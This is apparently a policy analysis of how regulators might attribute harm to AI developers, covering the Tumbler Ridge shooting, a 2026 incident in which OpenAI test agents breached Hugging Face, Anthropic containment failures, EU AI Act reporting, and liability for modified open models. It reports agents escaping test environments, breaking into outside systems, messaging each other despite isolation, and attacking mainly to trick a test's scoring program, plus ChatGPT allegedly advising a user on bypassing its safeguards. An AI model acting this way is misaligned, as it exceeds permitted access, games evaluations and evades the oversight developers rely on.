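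Participants judged the developer harshly in both stories that included one. When a malicious user ordered the theft, the difference between the user's score of 86 and the developer's 78 was not statistically significant (p = 0.054). Participants also thought the developer had been better able than the user to foresee the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may have meant the developer could expect some harm, not this particular theft, an ambiguity that also troubles judges. In both stories, however, the developer broke a norm by ignoring a warning or skipping tests, so the experiments don't show whether people would blame a careful developer.

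Participants rated the agent software, which carried out the theft, as more causal than the language model that had planned it. The gap was reliable only when the AI chose the crime (78 to 69, effect size 0.34). When the user ordered the theft, the gap was 57 to 52 and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). So in misuse cases, a company that supplies only the language model cannot count on the public to shift responsibility to the agent's maker. A regulator that did see the agent software as more causal would look first at its maker, and in the GTG-1002 case the spies had built much of that software themselves.

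In the story with a malicious user and a reckless developer, participants put the chance that the losses would still have happened at 59 out of 100 without the user, 29 without the developer and 24 without the AI. They thought the user was the easiest party to replace, yet still rated him the greatest cause, so people are not simply applying the but-for test when they call something a cause. But the estimate for the user was only about 23 in the version without a developer, so it may depend heavily on how the story is told.

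These results help predict how jurors and the public might react to a license review. They are weak evidence about what the regulator should do, because participants judged a bank theft with undisputed facts, not a company's failure to call the police. Public opinion also can't show whether a different safeguard would have prevented the harm.

### What the model said

To support their claim that the chatbot influenced the attacker, the plaintiffs would need evidence about her state of mind. OpenAI says that her use of ChatGPT fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. This counts against the chatbot having urged her on in the final months, but it does not rule out an earlier influence. OpenAI refers to more than 10,000 messages in total and the province to more than 29,000, though one count may include the chatbot's replies.

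Under the but-for test, this part of the case would probably not open a review, because the attacker may have become dangerous even without a chatbot's help. Police had previously held her under British Columbia's mental health law, and the complaints allege that the authorities had once temporarily removed guns from her home, according to CBS News' *OpenAI sued by families of school shooting victims in Canada's Tumbler Ridge*.

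The logs could determine whether a review opens under the loose reading of "substantial factor". A review would open if they show that ChatGPT encouraged violence over many conversations, because that is more than a trivial contribution. It probably would not open if the model mostly discouraged the attacker or wrote ordinary fiction. Mother Jones has since reported that ChatGPT advised her on getting around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If true, this would be a strong reason for a review even if the advice did not help her carry out the shooting, because the model would have been helping a user bypass the company's own controls.

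Material uplift is harder to apply here than in the biology trial, which measured only whether people could do something difficult. An attack with guns requires little technical skill, so a chatbot adds little to anyone's ability to carry one out. It could still provide uplift by making a person more willing to attack, but nobody could ethically run an experiment to test that. Researchers would have to rely on records of past cases, which usually lack a comparison group. A regulator would therefore have little basis for finding uplift unless it accepted the judgment of specialists. Some threat assessment experts told Mother Jones that chatbots make it much easier than ordinary internet use does to move from violent thoughts toward action.

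### What the company did not do

Courts do not normally treat a failure to act as a cause unless the person had a duty to act, because otherwise everyone who did not stop the attacker would be a cause of the shooting. Van Dort describes a gap in the law on reporting serious online threats, so OpenAI may not have broken any legal duty by staying silent in June 2025.

Suppose that it did have a duty. Under the but-for test, the question is then what the police would have done with a referral. In an invented calculation, the chance that officers would have followed it up is 70%, the chance that this would have led to treatment or the removal of guns is 60%, and the chance that those steps would still have been working eight months later is another 60%. Together they give

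0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25,

so the referral would probably not have prevented the shooting, although each step was more likely than not to succeed. Different guesses give different answers. With 85% at every step, the total is 61%. The attacker's history with the police could support either figure, because officers might have taken a new warning about her more seriously, or the earlier intervention might be a sign that another one would not have lasted. The police file may settle part of this, but no review would open on the public evidence alone.

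The "substantial factor" test gives the regulator little help with a failure to act, because the loose reading depends on what the model did. To show that the failure contributed to the harm, the regulator would have to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which leads back to the but-for test. The regulator could instead ask whether the company broke a duty. A license could create one by requiring referrals to the police, much as the DEA punishes drug wholesalers for not reporting suspicious orders.

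The material uplift test would be easier to meet if the law allowed the regulator to compare the company's silence with a referral, as well as the model with no model. On the first set of guesses, a referral would have cut the chance of the shooting by a quarter. Silence therefore increased the chance by about 33%, more than the 18% increase that was enough in *Sienkiewicz*. *McGhee* also concerned a failure to act, since the employer's fault was not providing showers. These figures would be enough to open a review, although the regulator would have to defend all three guesses.

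O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account matters more in a license review than in court. American courts generally do not accept later improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, partly to avoid discouraging people from making them. A regulator deciding on future conditions can consider such improvements, and could require OpenAI to keep the new referral rules, test whether they work and check closed accounts against them.

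### Eight deaths against a threshold of fifty

The main frontier bills count only harm on a larger scale than the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The attack killed eight victims and injured 27, a total of 35 people, but the FRONTIER Act requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident. The shooting would fall below that threshold even if ChatGPT had been its only cause, so a regulator using that definition would decide not to open a review before considering attribution.

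The threshold makes sense for laws about catastrophes, but much of the harm from consumer chatbots will probably come from smaller incidents. Mother Jones lists several earlier attackers who allegedly used ChatGPT, including the man who set off a bomb in Las Vegas and a teenager who stabbed people at a school in Finland. Each incident fell below the bills' threshold, and the bills do not let a regulator combine incidents to meet it.

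Lowering the threshold to one death without changing anything else would risk attributing killings to a model that had nothing to do with them. O'Leary wrote that hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. If 500 million people use a chatbot and one in 100,000 commits a killing each year, well below the world's homicide rate, about 5,000 killers a year will be among its users. The chatbot will have had nothing to do with most of these crimes. A lower severity threshold therefore needs a stricter rule about the link between the model and the death.

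Under one such rule, the regulator would open a short review whenever someone kills after the company has banned them for violent content. The rule would cover Tumbler Ridge, and the regulator could apply it from account records without first deciding what caused the attack. But a company could avoid reviews by banning fewer people, so the regulator would also have to check how the company handles accounts that its systems flag but its staff leave open.

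## The Hugging Face breach and Europe's definition of a serious incident

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its newest AI agents could hack, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its systems. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. In the Tumbler Ridge and GTG-1002 cases, the developer can point to a person who chose to do harm, but in this case OpenAI had trained the models, set the task and run the test.

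The breach is therefore easy to attribute, but it is much less clear whether the European Union's AI Act required OpenAI to report it. The Act defines a serious incident partly by the damage done, and the damage to Hugging Face was modest.

### What the agents did

The test, ExploitGym, gives a model a piece of software and asks it to find and exploit a flaw. OpenAI left off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure the most the models could do, it said in a July 21 statement (OpenAI (2026)). The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions and found that its customers' other models and datasets were unaffected,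 according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what METR and Redwood Research learned from the agents' records. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. An internal model that OpenAI never planned to release accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, for roughly 5%. OpenAI found that the attack had not improved the agents' scores.

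OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups took no payment, but their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A license review would depend largely on the answer, and the main public evidence is OpenAI's own account.

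According to that account, an OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff dealt with an outage that agents had caused, closed some of the gaps and let testing resume. The leaders of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings in the weeks before the breach.

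These warnings make the breach much more specifically foreseeable than the Tumbler Ridge shooting was. OpenAI could still argue, like the garage in *Rankin*, that it expected an escape at worst, not a break-in at another company. That argument is weak because OpenAI had set those same agents to practice break-ins with its filters off.

### Seven hundred agents and one developer

Causation is harder to test when an incident involves many agents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticized draft European guidance for assuming that one system fails and one harm follows. Its example was pricing algorithms at German fuel stations, which reacted to each other and pushed prices up without coordinating.

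The attack on Hugging Face was similar. If OpenAI had shut down any one of the 700 agents, the others would probably have continued, so hardly any agent was a but-for cause of the breach on its own. This does not matter in a license review, because the developer holds the license. OpenAI ran all the agents, and without them the attack would not have happened.

Suppose instead that the agents had come from two developers, that they had met on the internet and worked together, and that either group could have broken in alone. Neither developer would be a but-for cause, but both would count as causes under the legal rule for two sufficient causes, and each developer's license would come up for review.

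Flaws in other companies' software also contributed, and the agents might have failed without them. Those companies have something to fix, but that does not excuse OpenAI.

### When someone misconfigures the test

After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs for similar events. It found three, in which Claude models had entered the live systems of three outside organizations. The models were meant to be in sealed environments, but a configuration error had left an internet connection open, Hardwareluxx reported. Meta and the UK AI Security Institute also announced containment failures that summer, according to LawAI.

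Because of the configuration error, Anthropic could argue that the models were doing what the test asked and that the fault lay in the setup, an argument OpenAI mostly lacked. But an incident can have more than one but-for cause. The models could not have reached the three organizations if the setup had been correct, and more cautious models would have done no harm even with the open connection. A regulator would want the logs to see whether the models went ahead despite signs that their targets were real. If they did, correcting the setup would not fix that behavior.

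Three incidents in 140,000 runs is about one in 47,000, but this rate may understate how often the models attack outsiders when they can, because most runs may have had no open connection. If, hypothetically, only 300 runs had one, the models attacked an outsider in about 1% of the runs where they could. A reviewer would need the actual number of runs with an open connection.

Developers often hire outside firms to build or run their tests, so the person who misconfigures a test may work for a contractor. In American law, a business is usually not liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, but courts make exceptions for especially dangerous work and for duties they consider too important to delegate. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a mechanic's bad repair caused a car's brakes to fail, and the car hit another one. The California Supreme Court held the car's owner liable, although the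 owner had done nothing careless, because the owner could not delegate the duty to maintain the brakes.

Licensing rules also often hold a company responsible for work it contracts out. Under American nuclear regulations, a company that applies to build a reactor can hire contractors for its quality-assurance program but remains responsible for it. An AI license should probably do the same. Otherwise, a developer could escape review by sending its riskiest tests to a contractor that may have no license to revoke.

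The contractor's mistake should still affect what the regulator does next. A developer that checked the environment and received false assurances deserves a lighter response than one that never asked. If one contractor tests models for several developers, a single error could trigger license reviews of all of them, even though the useful remedy would be to correct the contractor's procedures. A licensing law would therefore need to give the regulator some power over the contractor too. The regulator could then have the contractor correct its error and add a condition to the developer's license, such as an independent check that a test environment is sealed.

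### Wide words for cause, a short list of harms

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
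- serious harm to property or the environment

Europe's causal wording is wider than that of the American bills. It does not require the system to contribute "materially", and "indirectly" covers harm that happens through another person's decision. If an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor who trusts it gives the wrong treatment, the system has indirectly led to the injury. But "leads to" may still require but-for causation, as "results from" did in *Burrage*. If it does, a developer could argue that an attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model.

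The company also does not have to be sure of the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) covers a parallel duty to report incidents with high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. One purpose of that duty is to warn authorities early about harmful patterns. A provider's deadlines start once it finds a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). That phrase does not require a probability above one half, so the 29% chance from the biology trial might be enough.

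The draft is weak evidence about the most capable models because it concerns a different duty. Companies have also complained that many terms in the definition are vague, according to DLA Piper (2025).

The definition's wording on cause is broad, but an incident still has to lead to one of the listed harms. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law. In LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude that only "serious harm to property" might plausibly apply. They add that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, which the agents did not damage. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive supports that reading. It lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which suggests that EU lawmakers do not regard data as property.

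The item on fundamental rights could offer a way around this. It is the only one of the four that mentions neither death nor the word "serious", and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. If the private data from Hugging Face included personal details, a regulator could argue that the breach counts. But Bastians and Herbosch see nothing grave enough on the public record, and OpenAI has described the data only as limited.

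A shooting like the one in Tumbler Ridge might count as a serious incident if it happened in Europe. One death is enough under the European definition, and a chatbot that had encouraged the killer might have "indirectly" led to it. The FRONTIER Act would reverse the results for the two cases. The shooting falls below its threshold, but its loss-of-control category, which requires no harm, would probably cover the Hugging Face breach.

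### A definition for systems and a duty for models

The reporting duty relevant to frontier developers is in Article 55 of the Act, which applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. They must document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must include possible corrective measures, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

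Article 55 relies on a definition of a serious incident that concerns AI systems. In the Act, a model is a component, essentially the trained weights, and a system is a product built around it for some use. The first draft of the law regulated only systems with a specific purpose. Lawmakers added the rules on models after ChatGPT came out, and LawAI points out that they did not adapt the definition. The harms it lists fit a faulty medical device better than a model that hacks.

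The Commission has tried to close the gap through its guidelines on general-purpose models, which count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Examples include cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights out of a secure place. Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI and other developers have signed, similarly requires a report if the involvement of a signatory's model "(directly or indirectly)" led to such a breach. The Code therefore keeps the Act's broad causal wording and adds a harm that the Act omits.

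A breach "related to the model" could mean only an attack on the model, such as the theft of its weights, and not an attack by the model. LawAI argues that the phrase covers both, partly because the guidelines mention self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights out. This is a good argument, since the model itself carries out the self-exfiltration. The Code also treats cyberattacks by a model as a risk that developers must manage, so it would be strange to exclude an actual attack.

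A developer that wanted to resist would do better to point out that neither of these documents binds companies or courts, and that the Act's text does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and a company facing such a fine could argue that the law must state clearly what it punishes. LawAI answers that courts read EU laws in light of their purpose, and that this duty exists to keep regulators informed about large-scale risks. It seems uncertain which side would win. The dispute matters less for signatories, because the Commission has said it will monitor whether they keep to the Code.

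The Code also covers "near misses", a category that the Act lacks. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) explains that signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks and reassess their safety measures. But the Code does not require them to report near misses to the AI Office. If an agent escaped its test environment but was stopped before it entered another company's network, the escape would appear in the developer's files and perhaps nowhere else.

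### What OpenAI reported

On July 23, three days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the company had notified the Commission, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Officials later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before going public (The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

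OpenAI did not formally report an earlier incident at RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to LawAI, OpenAI's agents flooded it in May with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. RubyGems closed new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files (The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*). Independent researchers connected OpenAI's agents to the incident in September. A week later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

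Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported its agents' use of a German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis wrote on September 8 that the Commission had confirmed a formal report about it. Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv is probably right, because it had been questioning the Commission about the missing reports, while Hennis writes for a training company and may have mistaken a remark about Hugging Face for one about the wiki.

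| Incident in 2026 | Damage on the public record | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki, spring | agents took over a dormant site | no, according to Euractiv |
| RubyGems, May | four days without new registrations, over 500 malicious files | no |
| Australian health portal, June | a breach | OpenAI has not said |
| Hugging Face, July | dozens of servers compromised, limited private data taken | yes |

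Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly and reports only the worst cases. The table is consistent with that explanation, but also with others. OpenAI says its agents used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. If that is right, the company may think there was no serious breach to report. Its staff also may not have known that its agents were involved until the researchers published. The company responded to the wider criticism by announcing a framework for reporting its models' misbehavior faster.

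Speaking for the Commission, Regnier said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box", according to Hennis. He was warning about the quality of reports, and his remark leaves open which incidents count. The Code encourages reports of doubtful cases by stating that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing". LawAI suggests going further with a safe harbor like the one in aviation, where people who report a problem are protected from sanctions. A license regulator would have to decide how far to protect developers that report themselves, as with GTG-1002.

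### Whether the Act covers a test

Even a broad definition of harm might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Many lawyers therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company plans, so applying the phrase to an agent inside Hugging Face's servers is a strained reading.

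A Commission official gave Euronews a different answer, according to Hardwareluxx. The official said the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market. On that view, a test's consequences bring it under the law, whatever the developer calls it.

LawAI makes a narrower argument based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. OpenAI released Sol commercially on July 9, after the incident began but before the agents got into Hugging Face. Because the Act requires only an indirect link, Sol's part could make the whole incident reportable, including the internal model's part.

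The result is odd, since Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. If OpenAI had tested the internal model alone, the agents could have done nearly the same damage and the company might have had no duty to report it. A license that covers training as well as release would not have this gap. In its advice on California's law, LawAI similarly recommends attaching the reporting duty to the developer, so that it covers all the company's general-purpose models, released or not. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet their state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

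The Commission is now testing the powers it gained on August 2. On October 14, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, announced that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays, without having verified it, a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients and that the Commission had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

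These requests are the nearest European equivalent to opening a license review, and the Commission could send them without settling the question of cause. A review should include an independent investigation, but GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require one, so the regulator depends heavily on what the developer hands over.

Victims have less help. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. It would have let a victim who showed that a company broke a duty of care, and that the AI's output caused the damage, ask a court to presume that the company's failure led to the output. The company could then have tried to disprove this. The breaches have revived calls for such a law, partly because it is unclear who is responsible for harm during testing (Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*). A license regulator could adopt the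 same presumption.

### Would these breaches open a review?

Under the but-for test, the Hugging Face breach would trigger a review of OpenAI's license because it would not have happened without OpenAI's models. The replacement argument does not apply because no attacker was choosing among models. Anthropic's three incidents would also trigger a review, regardless of who made the configuration error.

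The substantial-factor test gives the same results on either reading. Even Sol's small share would probably be enough on the loose reading, because Sol agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

The material uplift test fits poorly here because it concerns help to a person who wants to do harm, and nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic wanted to. Read strictly, it would not trigger a review of the incidents that are easiest to attribute to a developer. A drafter could fix this by comparing the chance of the harm with and without the model, whether or not anyone intended it. Without OpenAI's agents, the chance of this attack was zero, so the comparison would trigger a review. The regulator could also treat the breach as evidence of what a criminal could do with the same models, which would justify testing Sol for uplift with its normal safeguards on. For the internal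 model, the question of criminal use would arise only if someone stole it.

All of these results hold only if the trigger counts a break-in with limited data loss as harm. If a licensing law copied only the four harms in Article 3(49), the regulator would probably never reach the question of cause in the Hugging Face case. LawAI's proposal for California avoids this by requiring reports of listed events that anyone can observe, including an autonomous cyberattack by a model and the evasion of its developer's controls, whether or not harm results.

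## Deepfakes from modified open models, and who answers for copies

The Hugging Face breach was easy to trace to one developer, but several parties can handle an open-weight model before it causes harm. A company might publish the weights, someone else fine-tune a copy, a third party repackage the result, and a user with no connection to any of them hurt somebody with it. The regulator then has to decide whether harm from the modified model counts against the original developer's license.

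Realistic fake sexual images and videos of real people, known as sexual deepfakes, are the clearest case of harm from modified copies of open models. Most of the models used to make them are not frontier models. Their developers trained them with a tiny fraction of the 10^26 operations at which the main American bills start to apply, and those bills do not count humiliation as a harm, however severe. But harm from an open frontier model could reach victims by the same route, because modifying a copy would also be cheap, the person who did it would often be anonymous, and nobody could monitor or recall the result.

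### Victims and add-on models

People who make deepfakes with an image model usually use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) rather than retrain the whole model. LoRA trains a small add-on file and leaves the original model's weights unchanged. The file works only when loaded with the base model, and together they can reproduce one person's likeness.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, used uploaders' labels to count deepfake models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By the end of 2024 the site held 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", and users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times. Four in five of these models were LoRA add-ons. Some uploaders reported using as few as 20 photographs to train a model, and one tutorial advertised a training time of 15 minutes. One person whose model was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. In a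 narrower sample that the researchers labeled by hand, 96% of the 2,083 models of real people depicted women.

These figures count tools and do not show how many victims there were, since a downloaded model may have produced thousands of images or none. Most uploaders did not advertise a sexual use. The tag "sexy" appeared on 14.5% of the models, and far fewer carried an explicit tag. But the site banned suggestive pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags.

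Evidence about victims comes from other sources. Surveys cited by Hawkins and colleagues found that 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and that 13% of British teenagers had "experienced" one, which may include receiving an image as well as appearing in it. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that websites offering to undress people in photographs draw more than 40 million visits a month. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate imagery, and CSAM for child sexual abuse material.) They also cite a study of the forum 4chan in which 55.8% of the targets were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier research. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, recorded a 26,385% rise in AI-generated videos of child abuse between 2024 and 2025. The percentage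 is so large mostly because the charity had found few such videos in 2024, but the number clearly rose.

None of these sources records which model made which picture. Researchers have documented many victims and many tools, and the link between them is an inference. The inference is reasonable, but a regulator could not use it to determine whose base model was used to make a particular image.

The base model seems to matter. In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released Flux, an open image model of higher quality than earlier ones, and uploads of celebrity models to Civitai jumped that month. By December, 44% of the Flux add-ons that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Civitai depicted real people. The timing is only suggestive, because uploads had already been growing for nearly two years, and the researchers think cheap fine-tuning was the main cause.

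### Why uplift is hard to test here

Hong and colleagues could measure uplift in biology because their volunteers worked with a harmless virus. Researchers cannot run the same kind of study on nonconsensual sexual images, because each success would injure a real person and in many places would be a crime. A 2026 law in England and Wales lets the government authorize organizations to test whether models can make such images, but the scheme is not yet running, and the United States has nothing comparable.

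Some researchers therefore use proxies, such as pictures of consenting adults, though they don't know how well the results carry over. Others try to classify an add-on from its weights without running it. One team asked 155 face-swapping services to put a face on a nude image, and 70% complied. That shows how easily a person can get such an image now, but not how much harder it would be without the services.

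A success rate would also miss much of the uplift, which lies in how many people can now make convincing fakes and how many victims each can reach. A skilled person could make one with photo-editing software long before these models existed, but the newer tools let a teenager with no skill make one of a classmate.

If experiments cannot show who added what, liability could depend on the model's abilities instead. According to Mai and colleagues, Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg proposed in 2026 that liability for a fine-tuned model should depend on whether the fine-tuning introduced a harmful ability that the base model lacked. The rule suits a general model that somebody trains on abuse images until it produces them on request. It works less well when the ability comes from a combination. Mai and colleagues give the example of a general image-editing model and an add-on that reproduces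 one person's face, which together form an abuse generator although neither is one alone. They consider measuring each part's contribution an unsolved technical problem.

### Modified language models

The evidence that modified language models have hurt anyone is much weaker. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched the main public repositories for language models deliberately modified to remove their trained refusal of dangerous requests. It found 3,471 original modified models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies. In late 2025, when a free tool reduced the work to a single command, the number of new originals rose from about 89 to about 338 a month.

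The firm also found 1,643 applications built around such models and classed 411 of them (25%) as malicious by design, meaning built for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. An AI model classified them in one pass, and nobody checked its labels against human judgment. Even if the labels are right, they describe what the software is for and don't identify any victims. The study is strong evidence that many people strip safeguards and that some of them mean harm, but weak evidence that they have succeeded.

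Other sources add little. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report to President Biden from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that Meta's open Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login credentials. That passage does not indicate that anyone had modified the model. In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against treating that as evidence of safety.

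The warning is sound, partly because we would expect to see no cases whether or not such misuse was happening. If GTG-1002 had run a modified open model on its own servers instead of using Claude, no provider would have had logs that could reveal it.

### Dividing the cause between a model and its modification

Suppose an attacker succeeds at a harmful task 5% of the time with no AI tool, 20% of the time with an open base model, and 60% of the time with a modified version of that model. The modification does nothing without the base model, so an attacker who had only the modification would still succeed 5% of the time.

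The base model's developer can argue that the modification added 40 points to the 20% that the base model allowed. The modifier can answer that none of the 55-point gain would exist without the base model. Both statements are true, but the developer counts the base model as already present and the modifier does not. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids choosing between them by averaging each party's contribution over both orders in which the base model and the modification could be added.

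| Order in which the parts arrive | Points credited to the base model | Points credited to the modification |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, then modification | 20 − 5 = 15 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Modification, then base model | 60 − 5 = 55 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| Average | 35 | 20 |

A court dividing $1 million of damages in these proportions would charge about $636,000 to the developer and $364,000 to the modifier.

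Under the probability-of-causation formula, the chance that the base model made the difference in a given successful attack is (60 − 5)/60, or 92%. For the modification, it is (60 − 20)/60, or 67%. Both exceed one half, so each is probably a but-for cause. The figures add up to more than 100% because many of the successful attacks needed both, and the but-for test doesn't require dividing responsibility between them.

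The average looks more exact than it is, because it depends on who is counted. If the attacker counts as a third party whose participation is also necessary, the same method assigns about 21 points each to the attacker and the base model and 13 to the modification, even though the models are unchanged. Safeguards also make less difference than a developer might hope. If the base model refused every harmful request, and so added nothing until somebody removed the refusals, it and the modification would each get 27.5 points with the attacker left out.

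A license regulator does not apportion damages, so it can leave most of the question of who answers for copies to the courts. It needs to know what the developer should have expected on the day of release. A test of the unmodified model would have shown 15 points of uplift, but if modifications of this kind were foreseeable, the developer was releasing a model that could provide 55 points once modified. The relevant test is therefore of a copy that the developer has itself tried to make dangerous. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing its open model gpt-oss in 2025. It fine-tuned the model for biology and for hacking, and reported that even those versions performed worse than o3, one of its hosted models.

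### Who would answer under the proposed rules

Under California's vetoed SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the copy would have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer would have had to take the copy's risks into account.

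EU law also treats large changes to a model differently from small ones. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) cites a recital in the AI Act that gives anyone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model a provider's duties for the changes. The Commission's later guidelines limit this, as a rule of thumb, to modifications that use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The cost of modifying a model is a rough sign of where an ability came from. If somebody can unlock a dangerous skill for a few hundred dollars, the base model probably had most of it already, and its developer could have discovered that for the same amount. This rule fails for deepfakes, because the cheap modification adds the one thing the base model lacks, the victim's likeness. It can also fail when the modification is expensive. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $11 million improving a covered model's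 Portuguese would, if that took enough computing power, have become answerable for any weapons knowledge the model already contained.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from July 2026. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, regardless of how much was spent on modifying the model. Liability covers every frontier developer in the "chain of development", including those that trained the base model, materially fine-tuned it or released the weights. A developer avoids liability only if its part was too remote to be a proximate cause. Each liable developer can owe the whole sum and can then recover from the others according to "proportionate causal contribution". The bill lists factors to weigh, such as how much each developer added to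 the harmful capability and how close in time each one acted, but gives no formula.

Under the bill, a developer that publishes weights would answer for foreseeable catastrophes that any derivative causes within five years of the release. But the bill exempts everyone who has not directed a training run above 10^26 operations. The lone modifier in the worked example would therefore owe nothing under it, though other laws might reach him, and the developer would bear the cost alone. The exemption makes sense for a small company that fine-tuned a model honestly and could not test it for hidden dangers, but much less sense for a person who removed the safeguards on purpose.

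The bill does not cover deepfakes because its threshold is 100 deaths, 500 substantial physical injuries or illnesses, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths, injuries and property damage can be added up over 12 months, so a series of attacks the size of Tumbler Ridge could be counted together. The FRONTIER Act does not allow this.

The companion Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It lets a developer escape that role by proving a "substantial alteration", which requires two things:

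- someone else materially changed the model's capabilities, behavior or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen at release
- that change was the proximate cause of the harm

The defense does not cover routine fine-tuning or any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". It would rarely help the publisher of an open language model, because 10a Labs counted thousands of models stripped of their refusals, and no developer can now claim surprise when somebody does this. The defense might still protect a developer against a method of modification that was unknown at the time. Unlike the strict-liability bill, this one also covers companies that distribute or deploy a defective model, including those that fine-tune it for resale.

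Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would divide responsibility by intention. He describes an AI system as layers of human decisions: the objective the developer trained for, the training, the deployment, the user's instructions, and the supervision afterwards. The more specifically a party intended the harmful output, the larger its share. Someone who uses one woman's photographs to train an add-on has a very specific intention, while the base model's developer only meant the model to draw people, so most of the blame for a deepfake would fall on the modifier. This approach matches ordinary moral judgment better than the Shapley average does.

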